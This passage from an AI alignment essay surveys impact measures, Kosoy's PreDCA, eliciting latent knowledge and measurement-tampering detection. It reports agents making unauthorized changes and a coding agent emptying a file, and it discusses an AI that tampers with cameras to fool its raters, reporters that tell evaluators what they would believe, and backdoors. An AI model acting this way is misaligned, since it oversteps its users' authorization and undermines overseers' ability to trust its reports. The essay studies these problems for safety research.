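Krakovna and colleagues observed the first two in grid worlds and described the third as a problem their preferred baseline doesn't solve. The car needs a better definition of doing nothing, such as following the road, but it is hard to write one definition that works for every task.

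In a 2021 interview with AXRP, Krakovna said that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of values, crediting the point to another researcher, Rohin Shah. Shah conjectures that no measure can ignore values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work, all at once. There is no proof of this, but the vase calculation is consistent with it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already noted that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. A value-neutral measure would count eradicating a disease and losing a language as the same kind of change.

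### What do recent AI agents do with small tasks?

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that impact measures of this sort have mostly been limited to grid worlds, because they need an environment whose state the agent can observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty to language-model agents, but replaces the random goals with evaluators that a designer selects.

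Other recent tests measure side effects directly. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models did 201 small office jobs involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each job, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorized. The models made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on the company's internal ticket. Even when the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

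These results also bear on the hope that a task-directed AI will ask its users. Some requests were ambiguous, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email about a plan when she had sent two with the same subject line. The models were told to ask in such cases but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Even the most careful, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 20% of cases. A stricter policy of confirming actions cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% in the three models tested with it, but their task completion rates also fell by 13–17 percentage points. Training hasn't reliably solved this either. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained small agents on examples of what not to do, and none of the resulting versions learned to ask which contact the user meant.

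Newer models still cause side effects. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 150 harmless requests. The agents completed 95% of them, but only 37% without causing the particular harm being checked for. Harm was much more common than ordinary users should expect, because the benchmark kept only requests on which an earlier agent had already caused it. In one case, the user wanted a script that would add the contents of a second file to a first, without adding them again if it ran twice. The required contents of the first file were as exact as any physical specification, and the agent produced them, but it then emptied the second file.

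These two studies didn't require a general definition of a side effect, because the researchers could decide what counted as one for each job. That works reasonably well for office tasks. Three outside reviewers judged a sample of changes from *Task Success Is Not Enough*. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and split on some others, and the majority agreed with the official verdict on 72 of the 78. An email assistant can make only a few kinds of change, so a person can write down which ones are allowed. But an AI that invents a way to build strawberries could affect almost anything, so no list would cover all the changes it might make.

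### Could the AI think only about a small volume of space?

In the 2022 discussion, John Wentworth argued that it isn't realistic to define limited impact without a lot of information about values, such as which changes to the world people care about. Bensinger agreed that the AI would need some of this information, but thought developers could reduce the amount by restricting what the AI thinks about, for example to structures smaller than 10 micrometres or to a particular volume of five cubic feet. The AI would then have no plans for the rest of the world, and it wouldn't need a model of human beings to leave them alone.

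Wentworth replied that ignoring the rest of the world doesn't leave it unchanged. An AI that built nanotechnology in a one-metre cube and ignored everything outside would, by default, release waste heat on the scale of a nuclear weapon. The Hiroshima bomb released about 6 × 10¹³ joules. Spread over a day, that is roughly 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station.

Bensinger accepted that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows, and added conditions. The AI should be only slightly superhuman and do most of its reasoning at the level of a good engineer. It should want to think only about the cube and to build the particular machine its developers need. The developers could also put the cube in Antarctica or on the Moon, seal it and watch for toxic waste.

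With these conditions the heat looks manageable. A sealed cube that draws 10 kilowatts from a cable can't give off more than that for long, unless it releases energy stored in its own contents, and limiting the cable's power requires no theory of human welfare. Someone still has to think of heat and toxic waste, much as the user of the Outcome Pump had to think of explosions and windows. But the pump selected any outcome that scored well and that the user's conditions didn't rule out. As Bensinger pointed out, an AI that never thinks about the outside world isn't choosing its waste products to escape notice, so ordinary monitoring has a much better chance of catching them. I think this is the best part of the proposal, and it weakens Wentworth's objection.

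The proposal would require developers to control an AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and Bensinger didn't know what research would make that possible. The limits could also conflict with the task. Most cells in a strawberry are larger than 10 micrometres, so an AI that could think only about smaller structures couldn't check whether two cells matched. Developers would also have to locate the concept "this volume of space" in the AI's world model. If the AI later reorganizes that model, they would have to locate the concept again, or the restriction may apply to something else.

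## Could a person's preferences be easier to specify than a strawberry?

In the 2022 discussion with Bensinger, Kosoy argued that everything a person wants could be easier to specify than a strawberry on a plate. A safe request for a strawberry has to rule out undesirable side effects, and Kosoy doubted that anyone could describe those briefly. "The utility function of a given agent", by contrast, may have a fairly short mathematical definition. That definition would describe how to work out what an agent wants. Applied to a person, it would give that person's values without anyone having to list them, even values such as friendship or health.

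In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a goal that points at people in this way. An AI that followed *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) would do what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. Yudkowsky described CEV informally, and Kosoy hopes to define something like it mathematically.

### How could wants have a short definition?

Some utility function fits any behaviour at all, since we can always suppose that the agent wanted to do exactly what it did. For this reason, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, replied that such explanations are far too long. A good explanation should be short and should also show the agent achieving something that is hard to achieve by luck. In a simplified version, the score of a utility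 function U is

−log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U)

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation, and K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. If some utility function scores highly, the system is an agent and that function is what it wants. (Kosoy's full version also searches over the beliefs the agent might have started with.)

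Suppose a mouse visits 30 rooms, each with two doors and cheese behind one of them, and picks the cheese every time. A random policy would do as well once in 2³⁰ attempts, so the mouse's success counts for 30 bits. If describing "wants cheese" takes 10 bits (an invented figure), that explanation scores 30 − 10 = 20. A rival explanation is that the mouse wanted to make that exact sequence of left and right turns. It also starts with 30 bits, but describing the sequence takes 30 bits, so it scores zero.

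The method has more trouble with mistakes. Suppose the mouse picks the wrong door in three rooms:

| Explanation | Bits for success | Bits to describe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants cheese and made three mistakes | 17.9 | 10 | 7.9 |
| It wants cheese, except in those three rooms | 30 | 22 | 8.0 |
| It wants cheese but avoids red doors | 30 | 15 | 15 |

Picking out three rooms from 30 takes about 12 bits, which almost cancels the gain from explaining the errors. The first two explanations therefore nearly tie, and small details of the encoding determine which one wins. The third explanation is available only if the cheese was behind a red door in those three rooms and no others, and it assumes that "avoids red doors" takes 5 bits. If it is available, it wins easily, even if the mouse was just confused by red. On this measure, a consistent mistake looks like a preference, and many human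 mistakes are consistent, such as underestimating how long a job will take.

Kosoy's partial answer is that people recognize irrational behaviour as irrational and tend to change it once they learn about it. A policy covers every situation, so it includes what the mouse would do after learning that red doors are harmless. If the mouse would then go through them, avoiding them now is arguably a mistake. This argument is less helpful for errors that people would defend rather than correct.

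### How PreDCA would find the people

Kosoy's proposal for using such a definition is called PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. As the overview *PreDCA* explains, the AI's goal is to maximize its user's utility function, so it first has to find the user. For every hypothesis about the universe that it takes seriously, the AI would:

1. Work out which programs the universe was already running before anyone switched the AI on. A human mind counts as a program here.
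2. Pick out the programs that are agents.
3. Keep the "precursors", which are agents that could have prevented the AI from being switched on.
4. Decide which precursors are human. If one is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, discard the hypothesis, because it probably describes a simulation that someone built to manipulate the AI.
5. Infer the humans' utility functions and act on some combination of them.

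The AI gains nothing by brainwashing people, because the only programs that count are those that ran before it started. For the same reason, it can't create new agents that are easier to please and serve those instead.

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the proposal and simplified how the AI would find the user. The AI would start up in a room with one person, who could see everything it displayed while it watched them through a camera. It could identify the user by this close two-way connection, which it would have with no other agent. No other agents could be in the room, or the result might be "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a scientist accidentally merges with an insect. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves extending the method from one user to a group as an exercise for the reader, although CEV was meant for all of humanity.

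### Goals about computations

The first step of PreDCA needs a definition of what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published one in late 2021 as part of a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy explained to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that an agent in this theory has hypotheses about the whole universe from a bird's-eye view, not about its own sensor readings. To predict what it will see, the agent looks for places where the universe runs the agent's source code and checks what inputs the code receives there.

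An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the action with the best result under the worst distribution in the set. This gives some guarantees even when no single hypothesis describes the world correctly, the situation in which AIXI-atomic failed.

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains how such an agent can have a goal that doesn't depend on physics. The agent is uncertain about the results of computations as well as the physical world. For example, it may not know whether 13,872,901,381 is prime, or how an exact model of someone's neurons would respond to a kiss. Each of its hypotheses links the possible results to possible physical histories. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines from these links which computations the universe runs.

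The idea is that a universe runs a computation if and only if its history depends on the result. If someone types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display is compatible with only one answer, so the universe has run that computation.

There are intermediate cases too. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and can affect only a lamp, which is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if the output is 0. The bridge transform then gives a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 that the universe runs the program. The other 0.3 is the overlap between the lamp's two probability distributions, where the lamp would behave the same way whatever the program did.

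The agent's goal is a function of which computations run and what their results are, not of physical states. If the agent's theory of physics changes from atoms to quantum fields, it applies the same bridge transform to the new theory and can still evaluate its goal. This is a general procedure for rebinding a goal to a new ontology, which diamond maximizers lacked, but it works only for goals about computations.

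A physical goal can also take this form. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a diamond maximizer could care about simulations of the physics that defines diamond. But someone would have to write that physics down, and if the programmers wrote down the chemistry of 1910, the agent would presumably look for a universe that runs 1910 chemistry and might find that ours doesn't. PreDCA avoids this problem because the AI uses a general test to look for agents, so nobody has to write the program for a person in advance. I think this is the best reason to expect a goal about people to survive an ontology shift.

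### Why the original theory couldn't handle suffering

In the 2021 version, an agent could be sure that some computations were running, but it could never rule out others, because a closer look at the world might always reveal them. Since the agent also plans for the worst case, running more computations can never make things worse, a strange consequence called the monotonicity principle.

Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 0 to a universe that runs nothing and a loss of 10 to one that runs only a mind in agony. When the agent considers the empty universe, it can't rule out that the mind in agony is running there too, so it plans as if the loss were 10 and sees no benefit in preventing the agony. More generally, such an agent always treats the destruction of everything that matters as the worst possible outcome, and never treats creating another world as bad, however miserable its inhabitants.

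Most people think some fates are worse than death, so a goal of this form can't represent their preferences. Kosoy and Appel considered whether humans might not be the kind of agent the theory describes, whether the theory might be wrong, and whether people might have to accept the conclusion. In 2023 Kosoy also suggested that the problem might matter little in practice, because an AI that ignored the badness of some computations would have no strong reason to run them. That seems too optimistic to me, since an AI might run simulations of suffering people to make better predictions.

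Ogren's article presents a new bridge transform, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the principle. Roughly, the agent now assumes that the universe runs only the computations its hypothesis requires. The empty universe keeps its loss of 0, so preventing the agony is worthwhile again.

The change has drawbacks. Under the new transform, an agent that knows nothing about how computations relate to physics becomes certain that they are unconnected, whereas before it would treat every combination as possible. Making a hypothesis more precise can also add possibilities, when it should only remove them. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Nobody had settled whether it does when Ogren's article came out, and Ogren called the lack of a learning theory for these agents the biggest remaining gap.

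### Can an AI infer what people would want in situations they have never faced?

Yudkowsky replied to Kosoy in 2022 that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV. The difficulty is extracting it. People would train the AI on choices they made while it was still weak enough to be safe. A much more intelligent AI could then create options nobody had considered, and the earlier choices might be little evidence of how people would choose among them. No sensor measures what people really want, and a powerful AI could fool or disassemble the people who rate its actions. Yudkowsky thought it would be much easier to train an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

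Kosoy answered that PreDCA infers values from a person's program, not just from a record of their actions. The program determines what the person would do in situations that never arose. It ran before the AI existed, so taking the person apart later doesn't change it.

This deals well with the worry about tampering, but only partly with unfamiliar situations. The AI still has to infer the program from limited evidence, and a camera shows very little of what happens in a brain. Even a perfect copy of the program would predict the person's responses to both convincing lies and good arguments, and something has to determine which responses reveal their values. The utility function is supposed to do that, but the mouse example shows that the same behaviour can fit several utility functions.

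*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges a related difficulty. An AI can probably infer a utility function exactly only from an agent that pursues it perfectly, and such an agent needs no help. If the agent is imperfect, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of the AI's greater ability. Kosoy hopes to avoid this problem by treating people as good reasoners with slow hardware, whom an AI could help by computing faster. This approach would work better for a good chess player who runs out of time than for someone who doesn't know what they want from life.

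### Time pressure and near misses

Bensinger accepted that task-directed AGI might not be strictly easier than CEV, but thought that nobody could get CEV working within a few months or years of learning how to build AGI. If other developers could cause a catastrophe in that time, the first developers would need something they could use sooner. Kosoy hoped that researchers would work out the theory of alignment before anyone could build AGI, and then adapt it to real systems. But Kosoy warned that this might fail for AGI built with deep learning, because nobody understands well enough what it does.

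Bensinger has the stronger argument so far. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic about the theory, but wrote that most of the work remained and that it was hard to say whether a solution would arrive in time. The protocol was still informal. Meanwhile, AI companies have kept building more capable systems with deep learning.

Bensinger also worried that a rushed version of CEV that was 95% correct would carry a much larger risk of causing suffering on a vast scale than a strawberry-making AI that was 95% correct. An AI that tries to give people what they want has to model people in detail, so its mistakes can involve them directly. Kosoy could imagine an AI that overestimated how much pain people want in their lives, or one that learned that people don't want to die and kept them alive forever without any sensation. Kosoy thought such outcomes unlikely but agreed that even a tiny chance of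 them was terrifying.

Wentworth pointed out that "95% correct" could mean two things. If the AI's estimate of people's values is never off by more than 5%, the outcome should be close to the best possible. If the estimate is perfect for 95% of scenarios but wildly wrong for the rest, the AI may choose a terrible scenario because it overrates that scenario.

Wentworth also suggested that an AI with roughly the right values might accept correction, since people want their AI to be correctable, though we shouldn't rely on this without evidence. PreDCA offers limited reassurance because, as Kosoy acknowledged, once the AI was confident it had identified the right people, it would defer to them only as far as the inferred utility function required.

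### Do people have utility functions at all?

Kosoy's argument assumes that a person has a utility function for the AI to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as the basis of alignment. Among other things, it challenges the view that people approximately maximize the satisfaction of preferences that a utility function can represent.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes much of people's apparent irrationality to limited information, limited computing power and noise. Even if a person is better described as several agents, those agents might cooperate closely enough to act as one. Kosoy also argues that anyone who asks whether an AI is "good" or "safe" is already assuming that people have more or less well-defined values. That assumption can be useful without being exactly true, just as astronomers can talk about the Sun's centre of mass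 even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun.

I agree that it makes little sense to ask whether an AI is aligned if people have no values. But people could have values that leave many comparisons open, and then several utility functions would fit those values equally well. A small change to a utility function can completely change which outcome is best, whereas uncertainty about a few particles hardly affects an estimate of the Sun's centre of mass. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be equivalent in a certain technical sense. The conjecture turned out to be false as stated, although other versions may be true. So it isn't yet clear that even a perfect agent's behaviour determines what it wants.

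An inferred utility function could also depend on things that don't exist, such as the ghosts in the pointers problem. A goal defined over computations stays meaningful when the AI's model of physics changes, but the AI still has to decide which computation, if any, corresponds to a happy ghost.

### Are "agent" and "program" more stable than "strawberry"?

Kosoy's approach replaces a description of human values with definitions of an agent and of running a program. The mathematical notion of a program doesn't depend on what matter is made of, so no discovery in physics should change it. Whether a particular universe runs a particular program is less clear. By the definition Ogren describes, for example, the universe has computed 7 × 9 if it contains 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

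Martín Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, argued that the definition detects what the universe has information about instead of what it runs. For example, one program might try to prove a mathematical theory consistent while another tries to find a contradiction in it. If one succeeds, the other can't. A universe that runs only the first program may therefore contain the other's result, and the definition could count both as running.

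Kosoy has a good reply in the case of people. Suppose a program simulates someone who gets an electric shock if a search finds a contradiction, and the program outputs only whether they screamed. An ordinary search could produce the same yes-or-no answer without simulating anyone. But the simulated person would also have a long series of thoughts and movements, and a universe that ran only the search would contain no trace of them. The definition would therefore imply that a person exists in a universe that ran the simulation, but not in one that ran only the search.

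"Agent" has doubtful cases, just as "person" does. Chimpanzees, companies and other AI systems all pursue goals to some extent, so someone has to decide whose goals count, and a bad decision could leave some people out. The terms in Kosoy's definitions are thus less vulnerable to changes in physics than "strawberry" is, but people agree much less about how to apply them, and mistakes matter more.

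A short definition may also have little practical use. "The password to this laptop" is short and exact, but it won't let anyone log in. The agency score has a similar problem, because no general method can compute K(U), the length of the shortest program for a utility function. Kosoy expected that a practical algorithm could approximate the specification, but had not yet found one.

Kosoy compares preferences with a strawberry *and* no undesirable side effects. A strawberry alone is still much easier to describe. If an AI could reliably infer its user's preferences, the user could ask for a strawberry and the AI could infer which side effects they would mind. Solving Kosoy's problem would therefore solve most of the strawberry problem. The reverse isn't true, since an AI might be able to safely deliver a strawberry from a sealed laboratory with almost no information about what people want.

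## Can a goal refer to the object itself and not to its appearance?

Anyone who accepts a strawberry from a sealed laboratory first has to know that it is a strawberry. If they check through a camera, a good wax copy will look just as convincing. The temperature agent had the same problem with its thermometer. Hibbard proposed defining the goal over a hidden variable in a learned model instead of over the readings, but this works only if someone can find the right variable in a model that nobody wrote by hand.

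*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond, along with sensors and machinery. The AI uses a predictor, a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted footage this second model rates highest. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the AI could choose one that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera.

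The predictor has to take the swap into account somewhere in its calculations, or it would predict the wrong footage. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training the model to report such facts when someone asks, for example, whether the diamond is still in the room. This question is purely physical, and it doesn't depend on exactly what counts as diamond, since a stolen diamond is plainly not in the room.

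### Two reporters that give the same answers

Developers could add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. But two very different reporters would answer correctly on all of these scenes.

The first is a direct translator. Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, while people think only in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "abroad". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which of these places contains them. The second is a human simulator, which takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would say. The two reporters give different answers only when a plan fools the person, which is when developers most need the answer.

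Mistakes in the labels make this worse. Suppose people mislabel 1% of the training scenes, always because of the same optical illusion. A direct translator would then score 99% and a human simulator 100%, so training would favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of getting better labels. In one, a human operator plans a trick and then labels the result, since the operator knows what happened even if observers don't. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits one that an ordinary observer doesn't check. The operator's label then penalizes a reporter that copies the ordinary observer. It doesn't penalize a reporter that copies an ideal observer who checks all hundred, but that reporter will still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

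AI assistants could teach people more science, but the AI in the vault might still know more. In the most ambitious version of this approach, people adopt whatever world model predicts the footage best. That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". This ontology mismatch would leave people able to label the footage but not what happened in the vault.

Developers could also try to favour the translator by preferring simple reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so the translator might be simpler. But the dictionary gets longer as the two ontologies diverge. If the predictor works with rigid bodies, the translation is short. Each step down to molecules, atoms or quantum fields adds another layer, while the simulator stays the same size and could eventually become the simpler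 of the two. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers, but the example suggests that a change in ontology can make the wrong reporter easier to learn, even for a plain question about a diamond.

They found a counterexample to every method they considered, but they rejected a method if it failed in any case they could imagine, however unlikely.

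### What the 2026 theorems prove

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* using causal influence diagrams, which are networks of facts, decisions and rewards. An arrow from one fact to another means the first affects the second, and an arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent can see that fact when it decides.

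Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and the developers can check its answers about these against the same reports. No instrument measures sunshine, but sunshine affects the three measurements, so the AI can make a good guess about it. Sunshine doesn't directly affect the reward, though, because the developers can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

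An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one that the agent's own model makes most probable. An agent is robustly capable if it always does as well as possible on the training reward, however the conditions change. Friedl and colleagues then prove two results about an evaluator who rewards answers:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent could learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. It gives the answers that the evaluator would believe.
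- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions.

The first result inherits some restrictions from earlier work on what capable agents must learn. It covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best policy depends on the conditions, and the agent's answer affects only its reward. The weather reporter fits this description. An AI that moves diamonds doesn't, although a reporter that only answers questions about the vault might.

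The second result depends on weaker assumptions, but it is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. A method that "may produce" dishonest agents could still produce honest ones nearly always. Real training methods also probably favour some equally successful agents over others, and developers can inspect a model's internals as well as its answers. The theorem is still important because it rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, and most training rewards behaviour.

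Friedl and colleagues make an assumption that matters for comparing physical and human goals: the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, and every question refers to exactly one of them. There is then no ontology mismatch. Everyone agrees on what "sunshine" means and the agent's model contains it, yet the trained agent may still report what the evaluator would think. In the same way, developers could define diamond perfectly and locate it in the AI's world model, and still fail to train an AI whose answers depend on it. Ontology mismatch would add a further problem, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in your model.

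### A vault made of code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example of this in its experiments with language models. One of its four datasets turns the vault into short Python programs, in which the vault is a list that starts with a Diamond object in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then each run some code, and the diamond is safe if the list still contains a Diamond object afterwards.

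Three measurements play the role of the cameras: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements are still what they would be if the diamond were there. This is because the vault also contains a rock as hard as diamond, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report the shine and the description.

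The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones. All the measurements look good in half of the untrusted programs, but in a fifth of those the diamond isn't there. The task is to turn a model that predicts the measurements into a detector of real diamonds, without any true labels for the untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues scored each detector by how often it ranked a random real case above a random fake one.

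Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the maximum. A model trained on the true labels for the vault programs learned the distinction easily, so the difficulty was that the techniques lacked a way to specify it. "Diamond" also had an exact definition in the same programming language as everything else, and the setting involved no new physics.

The researchers wrote the tampering code by hand and no AI was trying to deceive anyone, so we can't tell from these results how often a trained system would tamper. The same problem arises for money in an account as for a stone in a vault. In another of the datasets, made of stories about an AI with a profit target, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and studies the transactions, but the AI may have faked all three.

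### Looking for the normal reason

A real diamond and a fake one can produce the same footage for different reasons. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using this difference. Normally, the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because someone made the fake match. Developers would search the predictor for an explanation of why the diamond usually appears on camera in trusted footage, then test whether that explanation also applies to the footage predicted for a new plan.

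In ARC's glider example, one sensor often fires 100 steps after another, and this happens a hundred times as often as it would by chance. The scientists could count every such pair of signals as a glider. Only about 1% of the pairs should be coincidences, so they would nearly always be right until somebody set off both sensors on purpose.

To do better, they examine the trained model. In the example, the model starts with a random grid with 10% of the cells on, applies the rules of the game 1,000 times, and reads the two sensors. An argument that treats every cell as independent gives only the chance rate. A better argument adds that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear in the starting pattern and that the glider's path is usually clear. This gives a rate of about 0.004%, 40 times the chance rate and within a factor of three of the true rate.

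Other patterns might also set off the sensors occasionally. The acorn, a pattern that starts small and spreads, might account for 0.01% of the excess, with gliders accounting for the other 99.99%. ARC would choose a threshold, such as 99.9%, and look at every explanation that covers at least that much of the training data. If any of these explanations fails to cover a new case, the method rejects that case. An explanation that leaves out acorns still covers 99.99%, so the method would reject a new case in which an acorn set off the sensors.

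The same caution also means rejecting gliders from unusual sources, such as a "glider gun" that keeps producing them. ARC therefore wants to look for the latest common cause of the two signals. If a glider passes both sensors, that glider is the latest common cause, regardless of what produced it.

The vault works similarly if the diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of a camera. If the training footage contains no attempted thefts and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, both readings look normal for a reason that never came up in training. A method with one sensor might treat the defence as tampering. With two sensors, the readings share the same common cause in the training footage and in the attempted robbery, which is that the diamond is in its place.

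A robber who fakes both readings is also a common cause of them. The method therefore has to find the particular common cause that explains why the readings agree in the training data. The Alignment Research Center says that whether the method can do this depends on details still to be worked out.

If it did work, it would help with ontology shift. One predictor might treat a diamond as a basic object, while another simulates atoms and photons. Developers could search either one for the reason the diamond stays on camera, so after a shift they could repeat the search instead of translating an old definition.

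The same idea might work for terms that science has dropped. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that models viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that there was miasma, because something real caused the pattern people associate with the word. If a poisoner used the guest list to target them, it should say there wasn't. Christiano and colleagues consider miasma a borderline case, though, and wouldn't count a wrong answer about it as a failure.

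### Which strawberries are real?

ARC applies the method to Yudkowsky's strawberry on a plate. Redness, seeds, a green stem and a certain flavour occur together much more often than they would by chance. In a detailed physical model, this is because the world already contains strawberries with all these properties, objects tend to keep their properties, and strawberry seeds grow into plants that produce them again. The object on the plate is a strawberry if every explanation that covers 99.9999% of this correlation in the training data covers the new object too. ARC expects the following verdicts:

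| Object on the plate | Strawberry? | Why its properties occur together |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit that a robot picked in a field | Yes | It grew from a seed in the usual way |
| A laboratory imitation | No | Someone designed it to look and taste right |
| An atom-for-atom replica | No | A machine copied them from another strawberry |
| Fruit from a plant with a synthesized strawberry genome | No | A machine copied the genes |
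| Fruit smashed on the way and rebuilt | Probably not | The repair restored them |

The replica has every atom in the right place but still doesn't satisfy the goal. The glider article's author first thought this was a bug, then decided it was right. Someone who asks an AI to move them across a room doesn't want it to kill them and put a perfect copy on the other side.

That seems right for people, but less obviously so for fruit. The two matching strawberries in Yudkowsky's more recent version of the task, which Bensinger also used, would presumably fail this test, since the AI would have to build them. (ARC thinks its approach could define that task too, with more work.) If all the trusted diamonds came from mines, manufactured diamond would also fail, although an engineer who needs diamond to cool electronics would be happy with it. Developers could add manufactured stones to the trusted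 examples, but they would then be deciding which histories count based on what the diamond is for, which is the same kind of choice as the one about isotopes.

### How far has the research got?

A gap in the method could make it reject every new case. Any new case has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of cells being on. Someone can split the explanation for gliders into two parts, one for grids with that combination and one for grids without it. The second part alone covers nearly all of the training data but not the new case, so the method rejects the new case. ARC hopes that a suitable definition of "explanation" would prevent such splits.

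Some experiments don't use explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a trained network's weights and record how each change affects its loss (a measure of error) on trusted examples and on a new input. If the network processes the new input the same way as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together. They tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model. For instance, a small checkerboard in the corner of a picture might make the model classify any picture as an aeroplane. Across seven attacks and four image datasets, their method had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. It also worked on language models that attackers had altered to hide the backdoor from other detectors.

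These are good results, but a fake diamond may be harder to detect than a backdoor. Keenan and colleagues explain their success by arguing that a hidden mechanism has to use combinations of weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would reveal it. But a predictor could use the same knowledge of light and matter to predict footage of both real and fake diamonds, in which case there might be no separate mechanism to find.

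The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has moved to a narrower problem. According to its *Competing with sampling*, it spent 2025 looking for methods of understanding a network's outputs that work better than running the network on random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives such a method for the average loss of a simple kind of untrained network, which hasn't yet learned any concept of a diamond to find.

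The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, says the search for wrong reasons is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK was solvable in the worst case. In *Returning to ARC*, written after coming back to lead the organization in 2026, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals concern explaining trained networks automatically, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But the glider method also needs to find explanations, and Christiano thinks that is less likely than not to prove tractable.

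### Does a general method need to know what people value?

Some readers of the ELK report argued that a fully general solution would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose a method uses cases that people can label to produce a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that answers "yes" in at least one case people couldn't have labelled. Developers can trust the new answer, so they add it to the labelled cases and run the method again. If every round finds a predictor that makes further progress possible, the process stops only when the reporters can answer every case, including very strange ones.

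In strange cases, whether a word still applies can depend on what people want. A surgical robot might, for example, turn someone's dog into its own mirror image, molecule by molecule. All the organs would look healthy, but the dog could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. If the robot did this to a diamond, nobody would mind. A method that judged both cases correctly would seem to contain information about what people care about in dogs and diamonds. But all its training labels were about plain facts, so it is unclear where that information came from. The critics suspected that no such method could exist, but they found no formal contradiction and didn't show that the repeated process would ever reach the end.

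The main reply is that a reporter doesn't have to decide ambiguous cases and can answer "ambiguous" instead. An AI that guards a diamond can then choose a plan for which the answer is clearly "yes". Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on there always being a predictor whose calculations contain the answer to some further case. This becomes less plausible as the cases get stranger, so the process might stop once it has covered the clear ones. Christiano and colleagues had also limited their aim to questions with unambiguous answers.

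The critics responded that knowing when to stop also requires knowing people's values. An owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't find the question "Is the dog healthy?" ambiguous.

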